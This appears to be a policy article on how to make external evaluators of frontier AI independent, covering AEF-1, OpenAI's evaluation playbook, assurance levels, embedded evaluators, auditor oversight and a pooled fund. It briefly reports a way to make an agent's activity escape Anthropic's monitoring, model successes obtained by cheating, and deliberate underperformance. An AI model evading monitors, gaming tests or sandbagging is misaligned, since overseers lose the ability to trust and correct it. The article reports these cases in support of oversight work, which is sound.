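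## Which rules would make evaluators more independent?

The best-supported rules would have a third body choose the evaluator, pay it a fixed fee whatever the verdict, and repeat part of its work. Those were the main changes in the Gujarat experiment. Neither Illinois nor the EU's Code of Practice requires these rules for frontier AI. Most of the rules that developers and evaluators have adopted so far are easier to accept because they still let the developer choose whom to invite as an evaluator.

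### AEF-1

An evaluator that refuses bad terms can lose the work to one that accepts them. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard from December 2025, addresses this by giving evaluators the same minimum conditions to insist on.

SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it applies each part. It asks for a pre-release model as close as possible to the one the public will get, and for a version without safety filters. If its access was too limited to judge something, it says so in its public report. It sometimes charges companies for the cost of an assessment and discloses whether it did, but it never accepts pay that depends on the result. It chooses its own methods and controls the text of its reports. Developers can ask SecureBio to redact confidential information but not unfavourable findings, and SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction affects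 its conclusions.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 also bars people from evaluating a developer if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. This removes an obvious conflict of interest with little burden, but Bak-Coleman's objections still apply because the rule does not cover donors' shares or the hope of future access.

The larger weakness is that outsiders often can't check whether an evaluator got the conditions it asked for. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects, using public documents. The contracts were secret, so the researchers had to infer access and independence from indirect signs.

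OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. They treat the tester's work and the contract's terms as confidential, and they require the tester to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the extract on publication does not limit its approval to those grounds. Another extract ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model will probably be obsolete by then.

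If OpenAI used such a clause to block an unfavourable finding, that would defeat AEF-1's rule on redactions. SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, may have negotiated better terms, but readers can't tell unless the two organisations publish them.

### OpenAI's playbook

In May, OpenAI published its own advice on the quality of tests, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). OpenAI wants each report to explain whether the test measures a capability, checks a safeguard or compares models. It also wants the report to state how much computing the evaluator allowed and to describe the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools and memory.

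These details can change a result substantially. OpenAI cites an AISI test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so that score was a lower bound. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after METR excluded successes that came from cheating.

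OpenAI also wants evaluators to check for refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. An evaluator that reports these checks will find it harder to hide a lenient method, so the playbook could make evaluators more honest and their results more accurate.

The playbook does not cover who chooses the evaluator, who pays, how long the work should take or who approves the report. A developer could follow all of its advice and still hire the friendliest evaluator available. OpenAI provides records of models' reasoning "where they are needed" to assess problems such as deception, but does not say who decides when they are needed. The playbook also leaves open how to test for misalignment, which may be the subject developers and evaluators have most reason to disagree about.

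OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline test in Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable, because many customers use Codex and a simpler setup could make the model look weaker. But evaluators also need to be free to try other setups, since an attacker may not use the one OpenAI recommends.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit can establish. The levels differ in how much the auditor examines and how much it must trust the developer.

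| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Can auditors do this now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, if the developer's information is correct | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | How well the company manages its risks more broadly, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | How the company's systems and processes work together, with fewer untested assumptions | Not yet |
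| AAL-4 | That the developer has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

Labeling reports with an assurance level would help with the expectations gap. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had to assume that OpenAI had answered its checklist truthfully. A reader who saw a low assurance level on the report would know that the conclusion depended on such assumptions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want developers, governments and donors to pay for research and trials that would make the top two levels possible. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold, for example after a developer makes a major change to its model.

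The levels measure the depth of an audit, and an auditor friendly with the developer can still do a deep one. A developer could also pay for an audit at the lowest level and advertise that it had passed. The proposal therefore also includes mandatory disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms to prevent evaluator shopping. Someone would still have to check that an audit labelled AAL-2 met the requirements for that level.

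### Selling other services and changing sides

The classic example used to argue for limiting an auditor's other business is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and, according to Tech Policy Press, ignored signs of fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, which would bar evaluators from selling a developer advice or repairs while also judging its models.

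If evaluators could not sell other services to the developers they evaluate, Irregular would have to choose between testing a client's models and hardening them, and Apollo between evaluating a developer and selling it monitoring software. This would be expensive for both companies because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Developers would also lose help with fixing weaknesses, since the person who finds one often knows how to fix it. A narrower rule could forbid evaluators only from judging safeguards they had helped to build. Both sides would lose less, but a large software contract could still influence an evaluator's verdict on anything it had not helped to build.

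Waiting periods are meant to keep the hope of a future job at a developer from influencing its evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives two American precedents. Senior auditors can't take a senior financial post at a client for a year after auditing it, and certain senior bank examiners have to wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, so people who leave a developer can't immediately audit it either.

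Such rules would be harder on AI evaluators than they are on bank supervisors. Evaluators already struggle to match developers' pay, and barring staff from moving to the best-paid jobs would make hiring even harder. Charnock and colleagues accept this drawback for some roles but think that excluding everyone with past ties to developers would be impractical, because too few people have the right skills. They expect to rely heavily on disclosure. An evaluator could pay departing staff during the waiting period, but this would cost up to a year's salary per person.

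### Evaluators who work inside a developer

Embedded evaluators work in a developer's offices, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. Charnock and colleagues want this arrangement to be continuous. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the developer could redact sensitive information but not criticism. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings. Serious concerns that this response didn't resolve would go to the developer's board and, in a later version of the scheme, to the government.

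METR used insider access to find flaws in Anthropic's monitoring during a three-week exercise. A METR employee could change one setting to make an agent's activity look as if it came from a different source, so the monitoring ignored it. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's systems. It also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

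Other industries have long had resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two at every nuclear power plant, and American bank supervisors are permanently stationed at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. These inspectors work for the government, and the plant or bank can't remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September to hosting embedded AI evaluators, but no law requires them to continue.

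Developers have several reasons to be wary of hosting evaluators. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their work, and supervising them takes up staff time. Their notes could also become evidence against the developer. A US court similarly ordered Capital One to hand over its security consultant's report after a data breach at the bank.

Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can restrict what evaluators take off the premises, but largely have to accept the risk of embarrassment, because evaluations are meant to find problems. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication. The clause might persuade more developers to take part, but those with the worst results would be the most likely to use it.

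Kalkar and colleagues object to embedding for a different reason. They think it makes evaluation on developers' terms seem normal and directs scarce experts towards questions that interest developers. A hospital or employer that uses AI needs to know how well it works there, which an evaluator at the developer's headquarters may never test. Embedded evaluators may also grow too sympathetic to the developer's staff, whom they see every day. The evaluation company could have staff who work elsewhere review their findings. It could also rotate the embedded evaluators, but each newcomer would need time to learn the developer's systems.

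### Publishing every commissioned result

The remedy for selective publication is to record each evaluation before anyone knows its result, and then to publish what it found.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator first write down its question, the model version, its methods and the evidence it needs. It would have to explain any later changes. Every evaluation would end with a public statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. "Insufficient evidence" would be an acceptable verdict, so a developer could not get a clean report by withholding information.

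SecureBio already publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when it considers disclosure appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends as much transparency as possible by default. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves much to its members' discretion.

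Under a strict rule, a developer that wanted ten quick tests of an unfinished model might commission only two, because it would have to publish them all. Some biological findings are also too dangerous to publish in full. A compromise rule could require developers to announce the date and purpose of every evaluation but require results only for models that they release or use internally. Readers would then notice when a report was missing.

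### Who checks the evaluators?

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

Kalkar and colleagues describe how such a body could work. It would inspect some evaluations at random and others because they had high stakes or had attracted credible complaints. If the evidence did not support a conclusion, the evaluator would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense. Repeated or serious failures would stop it from getting new work. They also suggest testing individual evaluators without their knowledge by including simulated cases in their normal work. For example, the body could supply a model with a planted dangerous behaviour and see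 whether the evaluator found it.

The reform that worked in Gujarat included random checks, whereas licences and audits did not stop New York's garages from competing for customers by being lenient. This may be because Gujarat's inspectors repeated the actual measurements.

Some American states have started with licensing or similar schemes. California passed a law in September that lets organisations become officially designated verifiers if they show expertise, independence and documented methods, though AI companies do not have to use them. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut will approve up to five verifiers in a pilot. These schemes mostly control who may enter the market. They could keep out plainly unqualified evaluators, but they would not show whether a qualified one had been lenient in a particular report.

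Proper checks on AI evaluators face two practical obstacles. A second team checking an evaluation needs the same access to the model as the first, which developers may resist. The people best able to judge an evaluator's work are also often its competitors or friends. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid the oversight body from doing evaluations itself, so it wouldn't compete with the evaluators it judges, but its staff could still be their friends. They also concede that criteria for accrediting AI evaluators do not exist yet.

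### A common fund

Under a pooled fund, developers pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. In the version Tech Policy Press published in July 2025, each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, that meant roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what a large American company pays for its financial audit. The fund would choose and rotate the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum would help set it up.

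Kalkar and colleagues doubt that a voluntary fund would last. They cite Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to protect the board's independence, but the board still relies on Meta to add money. Kalkar and colleagues want a law that requires AI companies to pay, as American drug companies have paid for the review of new medicines since 1992. Companies and evaluators would have no role in running the fund, and a public body would approve its budget. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto a repeat.

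A government could take over the choice of evaluator without creating a fund to collect the money. Britain's financial regulator, for example, can order an independent review of a company and appoint the reviewer, while the company pays the bill. A similar arrangement for AI would be quicker to set up than a fund, and it would remove most of the developer's opportunity to shop for an evaluator, as long as the regulator always used its power to appoint.

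The main objection so far is political. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading developers and the Trump administration have endorsed a "voluntary accord" under which developers would continue to choose and pay their evaluators.

### How a fund would change incentives: an example

Suppose a developer spends $40 billion a year on AI infrastructure, so it owes the fund $20 million. The fund draws an evaluator by lot from those qualified and pays it $2 million per assessment. A careful assessment costs the evaluator $1.5 million and a careless one $0.5 million. (Apart from the 0.05% rate, these numbers are invented.)

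The developer can no longer hire the most lenient evaluator or threaten to withhold the next contract. It owes $20 million whatever the evaluator concludes. To get a better report, it can make its model safer or try to influence what the evaluator sees.

An evaluator paid a fixed fee by the fund gains nothing by pleasing the developer, but it can make more money by cutting corners. It earns $0.5 million from a careful assessment and $1.5 million from a careless one. If the fund repeats one assessment in five and always detects careless work, getting caught must cost the evaluator more than $5 million to outweigh the extra $1 million. The evaluator would have to lose the profit from at least ten future assessments. If the fund repeated half of the assessments, losing the profit from four would be enough, but the repeats would add 50% to the fund's bill. A fixed fee therefore works only if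 checks are frequent or the evaluator expects a lot of future work.

The fund's managers have no reason to favour a particular developer as long as contributions are compulsory. But they also suffer little if an evaluator misses a danger. They may prefer famous evaluators and uncontroversial reports, since these are easiest to defend.

**Readers** benefit because they know that the developer didn't choose the evaluator. They still can't judge the work unless the fund publishes it.

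The fund would not solve the shortage of qualified people. If only two organisations can assess a biological risk and one has a conflict of interest, the lottery can only pick the other, which could do poor work and still get the next assignment. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and new entrants, but these could take years to produce real alternatives.

Developers would also still control access. A developer could answer a friendly evaluator's questions within hours and a strict evaluator's questions after three weeks. Under the compulsory scheme, an arbitration body would issue binding decisions in such disputes. A voluntary fund would have no such power, and an unhappy developer could leave. If five developers contributed equally and one left, the fund would lose a fifth of its income and all access to that developer.

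Finally, a fund concentrates power, because a developer would need to influence only the body that assigns evaluators instead of several evaluators. The voluntary version gives industry an official voice in that body. The compulsory version is better protected from developers but more exposed to politicians, who could change the law or pressure the public body that approves the budget. Kalkar and colleagues propose that independent auditors check the fund's accounts and publish the results every year, which would reveal missing money but not necessarily biased assignments. The fund could make biased assignments easier to spot by publishing the list of eligible evaluators before each draw and its reasons for excluding any evaluator.
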